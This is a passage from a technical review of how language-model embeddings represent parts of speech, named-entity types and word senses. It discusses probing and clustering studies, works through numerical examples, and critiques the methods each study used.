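The results matched this reasoning in all eight models and at all six values of k, from 16 to 512. They also held for a second estimator and for a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words. In the local regime, samples with more distinct nouns had a lower intrinsic dimension, perhaps because fewer occurrences of each noun reveal fewer of the ways context can change its embedding. In the global regime, these samples had a higher dimension, though the increase levelled off once nearly all neighbours were different words.

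In the mixed condition, estimates stay near those of the local regime in early layers and then rise sharply in late ones. This rise comes from the change of regime and could be mistaken for a real increase in complexity. A broader peak in the middle layers appears in both regimes, so it is more likely to be a real property of the models.

### Finding parts of speech by clustering

If parts of speech have separate regions, a clustering algorithm might find them without labels. Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax*, using about a million words from the Wall Street Journal tagged with 45 fine-grained parts of speech. They ran k-means on vectors from multilingual BERT, averaged over its layers, and gave each cluster the most common tag among its members. That tag was correct for 72.4% of occurrences.

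The paper's own method, SyntDEC, reached 77.6%. It trains a small network to compress the vectors, gives each one a probability of belonging to each cluster, and then adjusts the network to make these probabilities more extreme. For two clusters of equal size, if a vector's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the network is trained towards 0.69 and 0.31. Repeating this pulls vectors towards the cluster centres. SyntDEC therefore tags words better than k-means but provides weaker evidence about BERT, because it creates some of the separation between clusters itself.

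An older, simpler method that gives each word form one tag, regardless of context, scores 80.2% on the same data, while SyntDEC reaches only 79.5% even with spelling features added. Most words in running text nearly always have the same part of speech, so a method can do well without using context. Since 45 clusters have to hold many thousands of word forms, the k-means result does show that different words with the same part of speech tend to be neighbours, but it doesn't show that the noun "walk" and the verb "walk" end up in different places.

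Results from other languages make it less likely that the clusters depend on particular words. Gupta and colleagues also formed clusters from English text and used them to sort words in nine other languages, this time with 12 broad tags. Average accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 75.6% for clusters formed in each language separately. Accuracy for Japanese was 80.3%, even though it shares few word forms with English. The English clusters evidently separate parts of speech in other languages too, although punctuation and numerals may have raised the accuracy, and the scoring does not require a cluster to have the same tag in both languages.

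A word's different grammatical uses may also fall into different clusters. Using Berger's interface, a user could select words in layer 9 of BERT that belonged partly to a cluster of nouns and partly to other clusters. Many of these words, such as "master", can be either nouns or adjectives.

### How much a probe owes to the word itself

The same problem affects probes, since a classifier can learn that "of" is a preposition without learning anything about prepositions in general. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this by giving each word form a random part of speech, which it keeps in every sentence, and training the same probe on these labels. The probe can predict them only by recognising individual words. A probe that does much better on the real labels must therefore be using more than a memorised list.

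Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the random control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same label in the control task. The control therefore removes the cases in which context matters, and the best possible solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for unfamiliar words.

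Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, applied the check to Llama-3-8B. They passed activations from layer 30 through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A linear probe on these features predicted real parts of speech with 88% accuracy and randomly assigned ones with 54%. They conclude that word identity plays only a minor role.

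In the same study, a probe on the model's starting vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, also had an accuracy of 88%. Accuracy on the original activations from layer 30 was 92%, so thirty layers of context added only four points. The gap between real and random labels probably has a cause other than context. If nouns already lie near other nouns in the starting vectors, a probe can learn the correct label for a whole region at once, while it has to memorise random labels word by word. Part of speech would then be a real feature of how words are arranged, but it would depend mostly on the word's form, not its use in a sentence.

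The autoencoder's features support this reading. No single feature corresponded to a part of speech, but 498 features together predicted every part of speech about as well as the full set did. Classes such as determiners needed fewer features than nouns or verbs. Bondielli and colleagues attribute this mainly to vocabulary, since a class with few fixed forms needs only a few features that respond to those forms. In their test sentences, the pattern for determiners collapsed to a single value wherever the determiner was always "the".

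### Open and closed classes

Vocabulary size is also the main difficulty in comparing the geometry of parts of speech. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs are open classes, which readily gain new members. Prepositions, determiners and pronouns are closed classes with few members, most of them very frequent. In *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026) found that open-class words in BERT and GPT-2 occupy higher-dimensional regions than closed-class words, with vectors spread more evenly over the available directions. They take this as a sign that semantic richness helps organise the space.

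*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* reproduces this kind of difference in Qwen3-8B. In 10,000 samples of each class from ordinary text, nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. These samples contained more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 different prepositions. When the study instead used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension across the layers.

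The two regimes explain the reversal. The estimates used k = 128, and in the first comparison a noun had fewer than four occurrences on average, while a preposition had about 230. The figure for nouns therefore described how different nouns are arranged, while the figure for prepositions mostly described how single prepositions vary with context. With 400 occurrences per word, both figures are local and show that the vectors for one preposition vary in more independent ways than those for one noun. This agrees with Ethayarajh's finding that function words are among the least self-similar.

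The original difference can still be real, because English has far more nouns than prepositions, and a region that holds thousands of different words may well need more dimensions. But such a difference follows from vocabulary size and can be explained without grammar or semantic richness. The matched comparison covers only one model, two parts of speech and one value of k, and it does not test the finding about how evenly the vectors are spread. It does show that comparisons without matching can't settle the question.

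The same doubt applies to *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, which follows parts of speech through the layers of four models. The intrinsic dimension of closed-class words rises and falls earlier than that of open-class words. The study also trained a classifier on only two measurements for each occurrence of a word: its intrinsic dimension at every layer and how much its set of neighbours changed between layers. The classifier distinguished function words from content words with 88% accuracy, compared with 59% when the measurements were shuffled. For seven parts of speech, accuracy was 53%, compared with 17% after shuffling.

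The paper concludes that local geometry encodes grammatical role independently of word identity. However, it measures this geometry within single documents of 500 to 1,000 words, where "the" may occur fifty times and most nouns only once or twice. The nearest neighbours of "the" will often be other occurrences of "the", while a noun that occurs once can only have other words as neighbours. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise frequent words. Matching the words for frequency, as in the noun and preposition test, would show how much of the 88% remains.

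Function words change their neighbours most in the middle layers of the two decoders. The paper suggests this is because a preposition's link to its noun can form only once the model has processed the noun, but that conflicts with how decoders work. In "on the table", a decoder's vector for "on" can't contain information from "table", because "table" comes later. The vector is more likely changing to predict the words that follow.

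### "Walk" as a noun and as a verb

The most direct way to control for word identity is to compare different uses of the same word. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, collected 78 English word forms that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, such as "walk". They extracted the vectors from six decoders of up to 1.4 billion parameters, dividing each dimension by its standard deviation so that rogue dimensions would not dominate. They then averaged the vectors for each word in each class and split every average into four parts:

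average for word i in class c = overall average + word effect(i) + class effect(c) + interaction(i, c)

The word effect is what the noun and verb uses of "walk" share. The class effect is what all 78 words share when used as verbs, or when used as nouns. The interaction is whatever the other parts leave unexplained, such as a difference between the noun and verb uses of "walk" that other words do not show.

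For example, suppose embeddings have a single dimension, in which "walk" averages 10 as a noun and 12 as a verb, while "play" averages 2 and 6. The overall average is 7.5. The average for "walk" is 3.5 higher, and the average for verbs is 1.5 higher. The word and class effects therefore predict 7.5 + 3.5 + 1.5 = 12.5 for "walk" as a verb. The actual figure is 12, so the interaction is −0.5. The interaction arises because the value rises by 4 from noun to verb for "play" but only by 2 for "walk".

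The table gives the share of each part in the six models. The middle column covers all variation between individual occurrences, including variation that depends on the sentence. The last column covers only differences between the averages.

| Part | Share of all variation | Share of variation between averages |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 19–38% | 66–85% |
| Class | 1–3% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 2–8% | 10–24% |
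| Particular context | 56–72% | – |

Word identity accounts for many times more of the variation in embeddings than the difference between nouns and verbs. The interaction between word and class is also larger than the class effect, so the shift from noun use to verb use differs considerably from word to word. Some of this interaction may be a by-product of how neural networks compute. When Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages that had no interaction, many of the non-linear networks still developed a slight one.

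A small share of the variation can still be easy to detect. For the largest model in each of the two families, Houghton and colleagues removed the shared difference between nouns and verbs from the last layer's vectors and trained a probe to separate the noun and verb uses of each word. On occurrences it had not seen, the probe was right 90% of the time in one model and 94% in the other, compared with about 50% with shuffled labels. The noun and verb uses of a word therefore occupy different regions, although a linear probe can't show whether a gap separates them. The probe can also succeed without much grammar, because a decoder's vector for "walk" can include information from the word before it, and "the" or "to" is often enough to distinguish a noun from a verb. However, Houghton and colleagues attribute only a small part of the interaction to the surrounding context.

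With word identity held constant, part of speech accounts for between 3% and 11% of the variation, counting both the class effect and the interaction. This is a reasonable estimate for words that can be either a noun or a verb, at least in fairly small decoders. The figure might be higher for an encoder, which can also use the words after "walk". The calculation is impossible for words such as "of", which have only one part of speech and so no second use to compare. Whatever the vector for "of" has in common with those of other prepositions counts as part of the word effect. The results across languages and the probe on Llama's starting vectors suggest that this shared part is substantial. If so, most part-of-speech regions are neighbourhoods of similar words, with a smaller adjustment for how each word is used.

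## Regions for types of named entity

Names pose a different problem from parts of speech because new names for people, companies and products appear all the time, and one name can belong to several types. "Washington", for example, can be a person, a city or a government. Most names also consist of several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) probes two decoders for facts about places and historical figures, and in one of them, Pythia-2.8B, 97% of the names span more than one token. The starting vectors therefore describe fragments of names, which attention has to combine in later layers. If names of people still share a region, a shared word form can't be the only reason.

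### What clustering misses and supervised probes overstate

Ordinary clustering groups words by their most prominent differences, which can be in topic or word form. Thompson and Mimno (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, ran k-means with up to 500 clusters on three collections of text, after removing very common and very rare words. Many of BERT's clusters were topics, such as one with "rock", "dance", "pop", "metal" and "jazz". RoBERTa, a later encoder, produced some clusters with hardly any variety, including one containing only "game", "games" and "Game". *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021) found that even when each English or German word's occurrences were clustered separately, the clusters reflected written form, such as singular or plural, more than meaning, especially in lower layers.

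Supervised probes have the opposite weakness. They look for any direction that predicts the labels, so they could separate people from places even if little of the variation in the space lay along that direction. *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information* (Runge and Hovy, 2020) trained simple classifiers on eight kinds of entity embedding, with 500 examples per type. The classifiers identified the type well from all but one kind, even when there were 60 types to choose from. But the BERT embeddings were averages over the first 512 words of each entity's Wikipedia page, which often begins by stating what the entity is.

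### A probe with hidden classes

Michael and colleagues developed latent subclass learning as a compromise between the two. They train a probe to distinguish entities from non-entities, using roughly equal numbers of each from the noun phrases in OntoNotes, without giving it the entities' types. The probe has to reach its answer through 32 hidden classes, which the researchers then compare with the OntoNotes types.

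The probe first combines the vectors for a phrase, across layers and tokens, and passes the result through one small hidden layer to get a single vector x. Each hidden class i has a learned weight vector wᵢ, which gives the phrase a score sᵢ = wᵢ · x. The probability that the phrase is an entity is:

P(entity | x) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The 1 in the last denominator is exp(0), the contribution of a "not an entity" class whose score is always 0.

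Suppose there are three hidden classes and a phrase scores 2, 0 and −1 on them. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 8.76, so the probability of an entity is 8.76 / 9.76, or 0.90. The first class has the largest share of the sum, 0.84, so the phrase is assigned to it. If the first two scores were swapped, the phrase would move to the second class but the probability of an entity would still be 0.90. The entity label therefore does not determine how the probe divides entities among the hidden classes.

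It is also free not to divide them at all, since a single class can do the whole job. Michael and colleagues discourage this with two extra terms, both based on entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes:

batch term = log 32 − H(average class distribution)

instance term = average of H(class distribution of each phrase)

H is the entropy, and training minimizes both terms. The batch term is small when the phrases as a whole are spread evenly across the classes. The instance term is small when each phrase clearly belongs to one class.

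Both terms are needed, as an example with two phrases and two classes shows. With two classes, log 2 (0.69) replaces log 32. If each phrase is split evenly between the classes, nothing has been sorted, but the batch term is still 0 and only the instance term, at 0.69, penalises the result. If both phrases are entirely in the first class, the instance term is 0 and the batch term is 0.69. Both terms are 0 only when each phrase is entirely in its own class. Minimising the two terms with equal weights maximises the mutual information between phrases and classes.

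Preliminary runs on BERT-large produced the same failures. In the table, F1 is the B-cubed score against the OntoNotes types. The other columns give effective numbers of classes, computed as the exponential of the entropy. The eighteen OntoNotes types have an effective number of only 9.7, because some are much more common than others.

| Extra terms | F1 | Classes in use | Classes per phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
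| None | 0.41 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Batch only | 0.27 | 4.8 | 31.2 |
| Instance only | 0.23 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0.48 | 7.0 | 1.1 |

The probe spread nearly every phrase over all 32 classes with the batch term alone, and put everything in one class with the instance term alone. When both terms were used, its accuracy at telling entities from other phrases fell from 96% to 88%. Michael and colleagues chose the weights of the two terms by F1 against OntoNotes, so its entity types had a small influence on the method.

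### Which types emerge

In the main experiments, F1 was 0.50 for both ELMo and BERT-large. For BERT's starting vectors, which don't depend on context, it was only 0.26, barely above the 0.23 for a single cluster. Context therefore seems to matter more for entity types than for parts of speech, which a supervised probe could predict almost as well from Llama's starting vectors as from a late layer. This comparison is loose, because the two results come from different kinds of probe.

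The equal totals for ELMo and BERT conceal large differences between types:

| OntoNotes type | BERT-large F1 | ELMo F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo's vectors gave a clear class for people, while BERT's tended to group people with nationalities and with countries and other places that have governments. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT's tokeniser may be responsible, because it splits rare words such as names into pieces. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in design, training task and training data, and the experiment doesn't separate these factors.

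Both models also divided numbers in a way that the annotators hadn't. OntoNotes labels cardinal numbers ("three") separately from ordinals ("third"), whatever their size. The hidden classes instead grouped cardinals up to about seven with the ordinals and kept larger cardinals apart. Michael and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models distinguish small numbers from large ones. Spelling may be part of the explanation, since English writers often spell out small numbers and use digits for larger ones. Testing "3" and "three" in the same sentences could separate the two explanations.

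### What a missing type means

Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity (it rarely finds a category that isn't prominent in the vectors) but low power (it can easily miss one that is). The person class in ELMo is therefore strong evidence that this category is prominent in the model's vectors, while the near-zero scores for events, laws and languages are only weak evidence that the models don't represent these types. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe with type labels, its overall F1 on BERT-large was 0.87, so the vectors contain much more information about types than the hidden classes capture.

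Michael and colleagues suggest that the missing types require more specialised knowledge of the world. But these types are also among the rarest in OntoNotes, which puts them at a disadvantage in two ways. First, a rare type gets a low F1 if it shares a class with a much more common one. If 100 laws share a class with 9,900 organisations, the laws have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.01, so their F1 is 0.02. The score would be the same whether the laws formed a tight cluster within that class or were scattered among the organisations.

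The batch term also rewards splitting common types more than separating rare ones. Splitting a class with 20% of the phrases into halves raises the entropy of the average distribution by 0.14. Moving a type with 0.5% of the phrases out of that class and into a class of its own raises it by only 0.02. A fairer test for laws would use a sample with equal numbers of each type.

Even when the probe succeeds, its classes may reflect the clues that mark a phrase as an entity, because training favours classes that help the probe recognise entities. A month or a percent sign is a strong clue, and dates and percentages are the two types with the highest scores in BERT. The instance term also rewards confident assignments, so the low number of classes per phrase is not evidence of gaps between the types. Latent subclass learning can show that a type has a region that stands out without type labels.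 A supervised probe cannot show this, but it is still not enough to show that the type forms a separate cluster.

### Mentions of one entity in decoders

Recent work on decoders has mostly addressed the narrower question of whether different mentions of the same entity lie together. It usually represents each mention by the vector of the name's last token, and *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) supports this choice. The study regenerated the full name exactly 93% of the time from the last token's vector in layer 20 of Phi-2. The best result for random three-token sequences was 19%.

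Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, studied about 160,000 mentions of 7,877 entities in five decoders, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They fed each sentence to the model twice in a row and took the vector from the second copy, so that it could reflect words that come after the name. They computed a centroid for each entity and assigned every mention to the nearest centroid. Their F1 score combines purity (the share of mentions in each group that belong to its most common entity) with inverse purity (the share of an entity's mentions that are nearest to its own centroid).

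This procedure fails in high dimensions because each mention's vector is included in its own entity's centroid. With 21 random vectors per entity, about the average here, the expected squared distance from a vector to its own entity's centroid is 0.95 times the vector's squared length, compared with 1.05 times for another entity's centroid. Chance variation hides this difference in a few dimensions but not in thousands. Random vectors with 4,096 dimensions scored 0.99, higher than Llama-2-7B's 0.93. Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the models' vectors to 20 dimensions, at which random vectors score 0.01 and Llama-2-7B scores 0.91.

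They reduced the vectors with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The result is closer to a supervised probe than to unsupervised clustering. The random vectors are also a weak baseline, because the researchers generated them directly in 20 dimensions instead of reducing them in the same way. FastText, a static method whose vectors were reduced, scored 0.85, so much of the grouping comes from the names themselves.

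Two harder tests reduce the influence of the name. The first uses names that several entities share, such as "Georgia" for the country and the US state. The second measures how well an entity's mentions cluster together as the names used for it differ more. Scores are F1 averaged over difficulty levels, with each decoder at its best layer.

| Vectors | Shared names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| Random for each mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |
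| Random for each name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |

For shared names, the random-vector baseline is already 0.67, because mentions only have to be sorted among the few entities with the same name. The decoders still score clearly higher. For varied names, the Llama models score well above FastText, but GPT-2 scores only slightly above it. Even Llama-2-7B scores poorly when an entity's names have almost nothing in common. For example, it scored only 0.5 on the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés".

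Mentions with varied names group best about a fifth of the way through the network. In Llama-2-7B, the grouping score rises from 0.29 before the first layer to 0.82 at layer 7, then falls to 0.64 by the end. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with the grouping in later layers. They also found that the grouping is related to the model's output. For organisations with similar names, Llama-2-7B completed prompts such as "[X] was founded in" consistently 71% of the time, compared with 39% for organisations with very different names. Scattered vectors may therefore cause inconsistent answers, but an unfamiliar name could cause both.

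### Entities of one type in decoders

In the same study, the entity closest to Tesla, Inc. in Llama-2-13B was Nissan, another car maker, which hints that entities of one type are neighbours. An earlier test of smaller models, *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), was less encouraging. It tested whether models could pick, from 21 candidates, the entity of the same kind as a given one. Questions that static vectors could answer were removed. On kinds they had not seen in training, linear probes were right 16% of the time with BERT and 4% with GPT-2, compared with 5% for chance and 80% for people.

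In *NER Retriever*, Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence for larger decoders. They took 20 sentences for each of 20 fine-grained types, such as drugs and diseases. They then formed equal numbers of same-type and different-type pairs and measured each pair's cosine similarity. Their score is the probability that a random same-type pair is more similar than a random different-type pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the best layer and component of each model.

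| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 |
| T5-11B (encoder part) | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 7B | 0.56 |

Llama's vectors reflect entity type fairly well, while Mistral's and Gemma's score close to chance. Llama's score is probably a little too high because it is the best of 416 candidates, and it comes from the value vectors that attention computes in block 17 of 32, not from the main activations. The low scores for Mistral and Gemma don't rule out regions, because a few rogue dimensions can dominate cosine similarity and a vector can also contain information about other entities. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that, while a decoder processes the description of one entity, its vectors also encode traits of the previous one, in a largely different form. The vectors for two people might therefore be less similar if the people are mentioned after different kinds of entity.

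Shachar and colleagues also present a plot with dense, clearly separate groups for 25 types, but it doesn't show Llama's own space. Before plotting, they passed the vectors through a small network trained to pull entities towards the name of their type and push them away from others. They then made the plot with UMAP, which can exaggerate gaps. The trained network also improved results in a search task, where a query such as "politician" should retrieve sentences that mention one. For a type with K relevant sentences, the score is the share of the top K results that are correct. The average score was 0.16 with Llama's original vectors and 0.34 with the trained network.

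Supervised methods again extract much more. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a detector with fewer than 300,000 parameters to find entity mentions from a single early layer. Using layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B, it found 93% of the mentions in 13 datasets, and detection was nearly as good after the first layer. The researchers then added a larger network trained on type labels. On OntoNotes, the combined system found and typed entities with an F1 of 80% to 82% across three Llama models, 82% with BERT-base and 85% with RoBERTa-base. Entity types are therefore about as easy to extract from these decoders as from BERT, at least for a network with more than 7 million parameters. These results don't show whether the types have regions that stand out without labels.

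The best layer seems to depend on what is being decoded. Mentions can be detected almost from the first layer, entities are best identified about a fifth of the way through Llama-2-7B, and entity type is clearest near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) finds that attributes such as a person's birthplace or occupation are easiest to decode about three quarters of the way through. This order would make sense if a model first assembles a name and then retrieves facts about it, but the studies use different models and methods, and no experiment has compared all four kinds of information.

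The main question about entity types remains open for current decoders. Nobody appears to have applied latent subclass learning to these models, although Morand and colleagues have shown that the detection task this method needs works well. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* covers people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages in models as recent as Qwen3-14B, but it looks for attributes within each category and doesn't test whether the categories occupy different regions. The decoders that Shachar and colleagues compared have only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test on much larger models. Such a test should use only pairs of different entities, because mentions of the same entity lie close together and could make a type look more compact than it is.

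## Reading a word's sense from its position

Word senses allow a cleaner test than parts of speech or entity types because the word can stay the same. If every vector comes from an occurrence of "bank", word form can't explain why the financial uses lie in one place and the river uses in another. Word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing a word's sense in context, is also long established, so labelled texts and standard test sets already exist.

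### The nearest-centroid rule

The simplest way to read a sense from a position needs only averages. For each sense s of a word, take the training occurrences with that sense, n_s in number, and average their vectors:

μ_s = (1 / n_s) Σ xᵢ

A new occurrence x then gets the sense whose centroid is closest:

sense(x) = the s with the highest cos(x, μ_s)

Suppose vectors have only two dimensions and the training text contains three financial and three river occurrences of "bank". The financial ones lie at (9, 3), (8, 2) and (7, 1), so their centroid is (8, 2). The river ones lie at (5, 6), (1, 8) and (0, 10), so their centroid is (2, 8). A new occurrence at (6, 5) has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the financial centroid and 0.81 with the river centroid, so the rule labels it financial. Euclidean distance gives the same label, since the new occurrence is 3.6 from the financial centroid and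 5.0 from the river centroid.

A common variant skips the averaging. *Improved Word Sense Disambiguation Using Pre-Trained Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) gives a new occurrence the sense of the single training vector with the highest cosine similarity to it. In the example, that vector is the river occurrence at (5, 6), with a similarity of 0.98, so the answer changes. Averaging protects against one unusual sentence like this, but it also discards information about spread, and the river vectors are much more spread out than the financial ones.

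With Euclidean distance, the boundary between two centroids is flat and lies halfway between them. This makes the rule a linear classifier, but a very restricted one, since the centroids alone determine the boundary and no further training adjusts it to reduce errors. As with other linear classifiers, high accuracy on new text is evidence that the senses occupy different regions, but not that gaps separate those regions.

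### "Die" on a map and in a test

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, applied this rule to the smaller BERT. They first mapped word senses with a tool that retrieves 1,000 sentences containing a chosen word from the introductions of Wikipedia articles and plots the word's vectors at one layer with UMAP. On the map for "die", three meanings form well-separated clusters, one of which is ordered roughly by how many people died. Their companion article shows "walk" dividing into nouns and verbs, and "class" into social classes, school classes, class-action lawsuits and mathematical equivalence classes. These maps are only suggestive, because UMAP can exaggerate gaps and the researchers named the clusters by hand.

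They computed centroids from SemCor and used them to classify words in a standard test collection that covers 3,669 senses. Vectors from the last layer gave an F1 of 71.1. ELMo's vectors scored 70.1 with the same procedure, and always choosing a word's most common sense scored 64.8.

The gain is only 6.3 points partly because a few common senses account for most uses, which makes the baseline hard to beat. The rule also falls back on the most common sense for any word missing from SemCor, so the whole gain comes from words that SemCor contains. Even for those words, it cannot choose a sense that has no example there. WordNet's fine distinctions lower the score further. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2020) reports a score of 72.2 on the same collection, using the sum of the smaller BERT's last four layers. Merging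 senses from the same domain, such as finance, raised the score to 82.0. It also raised the most-common-sense baseline to 76.2, so the task became easier but the gain did not increase.

In the Coenen and Reif experiment, accuracy rose with each layer up to the last. The maps, however, often show more separate clusters in the middle layers, and these partly merge towards the end. Both can be true because the rule only requires each vector to be closer to the right centroid than to the others. Clusters can move closer together without changing which centroid is nearest.

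### Fewer dimensions

Coenen and colleagues also tested whether all 768 dimensions are needed to represent a word's sense. They trained a matrix to project the vectors into a smaller space, raising the average cosine similarity between occurrences with the same sense and lowering the average between occurrences with different senses. The training objective gave no extra reward for changing either average by more than 0.1. Without this limit, training merely pushed well-separated clusters further apart. They used random matrices of the same size as a control. The table gives the accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule after each projection.

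| Dimensions | Trained projection | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| 512 | 71.5 | 70.5 |
| 256 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 64 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

With 128 dimensions, the trained projection is as accurate as the original vectors, and the random projection loses only about 1.5 points because random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of c, projecting them to m random dimensions typically changes it by about (1 − c²) / √m. For a similarity of 0.7, this is 0.05 with 128 dimensions and 0.13 with 16. Almost any projection to 128 dimensions would therefore keep most of the accuracy, so high accuracy at that size is only weak evidence of where BERT encodes senses.

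The difference between the two columns grows from 0.5 points at 768 dimensions to 4.3 at 16, so some directions contain more information about sense than others. But 16 dimensions are still too few, because even the trained projection barely beats the most-frequent-sense baseline at that size.

Coenen and colleagues conjecture that BERT has separate subspaces for meaning and syntax. To test this, they multiplied their matrix by one that another study had trained to recover grammatical structure. The singular values of the product, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, fell to zero faster than those of either matrix alone. This is weak support, because two identical subspaces could produce a similar pattern. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares its singular values, which makes them fall faster relative to the largest.

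### Adding a sentence with the other sense

If context determines a word's position, changing the context should move the vector. Coenen and colleagues tested this on 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses. In one pair, a man "went to London" in the first sentence and another "went prone on his stomach" in the second. For each occurrence, they compared its similarity to the centroid of its own sense with its similarity to the centroid of the other sense in the pair:

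similarity ratio = cos(x, μ_own) / cos(x, μ_other)

If the new occurrence of "bank" in the earlier example is financial, its ratio is 0.90 / 0.81, or about 1.1. A ratio below 1 means the nearest-centroid rule gives the wrong sense. The researchers then joined the two sentences with "and" and measured the ratios again.

The average ratio fell at every layer. In the last layer, it fell from 1.43 to 1.28, and the share of misclassified occurrences rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. The trained projection reduced these error rates only slightly, to 2.27% and 7.31%. Joining a random sentence instead did not change the ratios.

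The 2.43% error rate is much lower than the rate in the SemCor test, partly because the rule had only two senses to choose from. The centroids also seem to include the vectors being classified, which makes the original sentences even easier to classify. This could exaggerate the rise in errors, since the joined sentences produce new vectors that were not part of any average. But adding a random sentence also produces new vectors, and it did not lower the ratios, so the movement depends on what the added sentence contains. Because nothing else changed, the experiment shows that context causes a vector to move in a predictable direction.

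More than nine in ten occurrences stayed closer to the centroid of their own sense, so the paper's conclusion that tokens "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors" is too strong. The added sentence also contained the same word, with almost the same starting vector. Attention might mix two occurrences of "went" because they are the same word, and have much less effect when the added sentence is only about a related topic. Adding a sentence that fits the other sense but doesn't contain the word would test this.

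The experiment also doesn't show that BERT confuses the two senses when it uses the vector. The errors come from the nearest-centroid rule, which is not part of BERT, and the researchers did not measure whether BERT's predictions changed. A vector may move towards another centroid along directions that have little effect on the output.

Measuring that effect requires changing a vector while the model runs. Scott and colleagues did this in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen by copying a word's activation from one sentence into another at a single layer. They then compared the model's ten most likely next tokens with those for the source sentence. For words with unrelated meanings, the overlap was 66% to 79% after swaps in the middle layers and 95% to 97% in late layers.

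The late-layer figures provide little evidence about senses. A decoder computes its next-token prediction directly from the last layer's vector, so replacing this vector also replaces the prediction. Swapping vectors in the middle layers is a better test, but it transfers everything the vector contains about its sentence, including grammar and topic. An experiment on senses alone would move the vector only along the line between two sense centroids.

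### Rare senses and how many examples they need

Labelled text is scarce for most senses, so it matters how many examples a method needs. This scarcity limited the nearest-neighbour variant that Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) tested in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*. They compared BERT with ELMo and with Flair, a recurrent model that reads text character by character. On the Senseval-3 test, BERT scored 78.6, ELMo 70.7 and Flair 68.8, while always choosing the most common sense scored 59.0. In their t-SNE plots of six senses of "bank", Flair's vectors are scattered, ELMo's are slightly better separated, and some of BERT's senses form clear clusters.

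Senseval-3 comes with its own training text, which has about 33 examples for each sense of a word. On a test that required training on SemCor, with about 7 examples per sense, BERT's advantage over always choosing the most common sense fell from 20 points to 11. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the drop to sparse data and to differences between the training and test texts. When there are few examples, the one nearest to a new sentence may share its topic but use the word in a different sense. In one error, the nearest-neighbor rule matched a "grass bank" to a "river bank" because both sentences had a military setting.

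Another apparent error seems to come from the labels. Two sentences use "land bank" for a company's stock of land, but the annotators marked "bank" as a supply in one and as a financial institution in the other.

Loureiro and colleagues measured the effect of training size on 20 nouns, each with two to five clearly different senses. They took sentences from Wikipedia and labelled each noun with the page it linked to. They compared fine-tuning, which trains BERT itself further on the labelled sentences, with centroids from the larger BERT. The table shows results with all the training sentences, about 1,160 per noun on average, and with 1% of them. Macro F1 weights every sense equally, however rare.

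| Measure | Centroids, 1% | Centroids, all | Fine-tuning, 1% | Fine-tuning, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.5 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| Macro F1 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 95.1 |
| F1 for the rarest sense | 91.6 | 96.6 | 52.1 | 91.0 |

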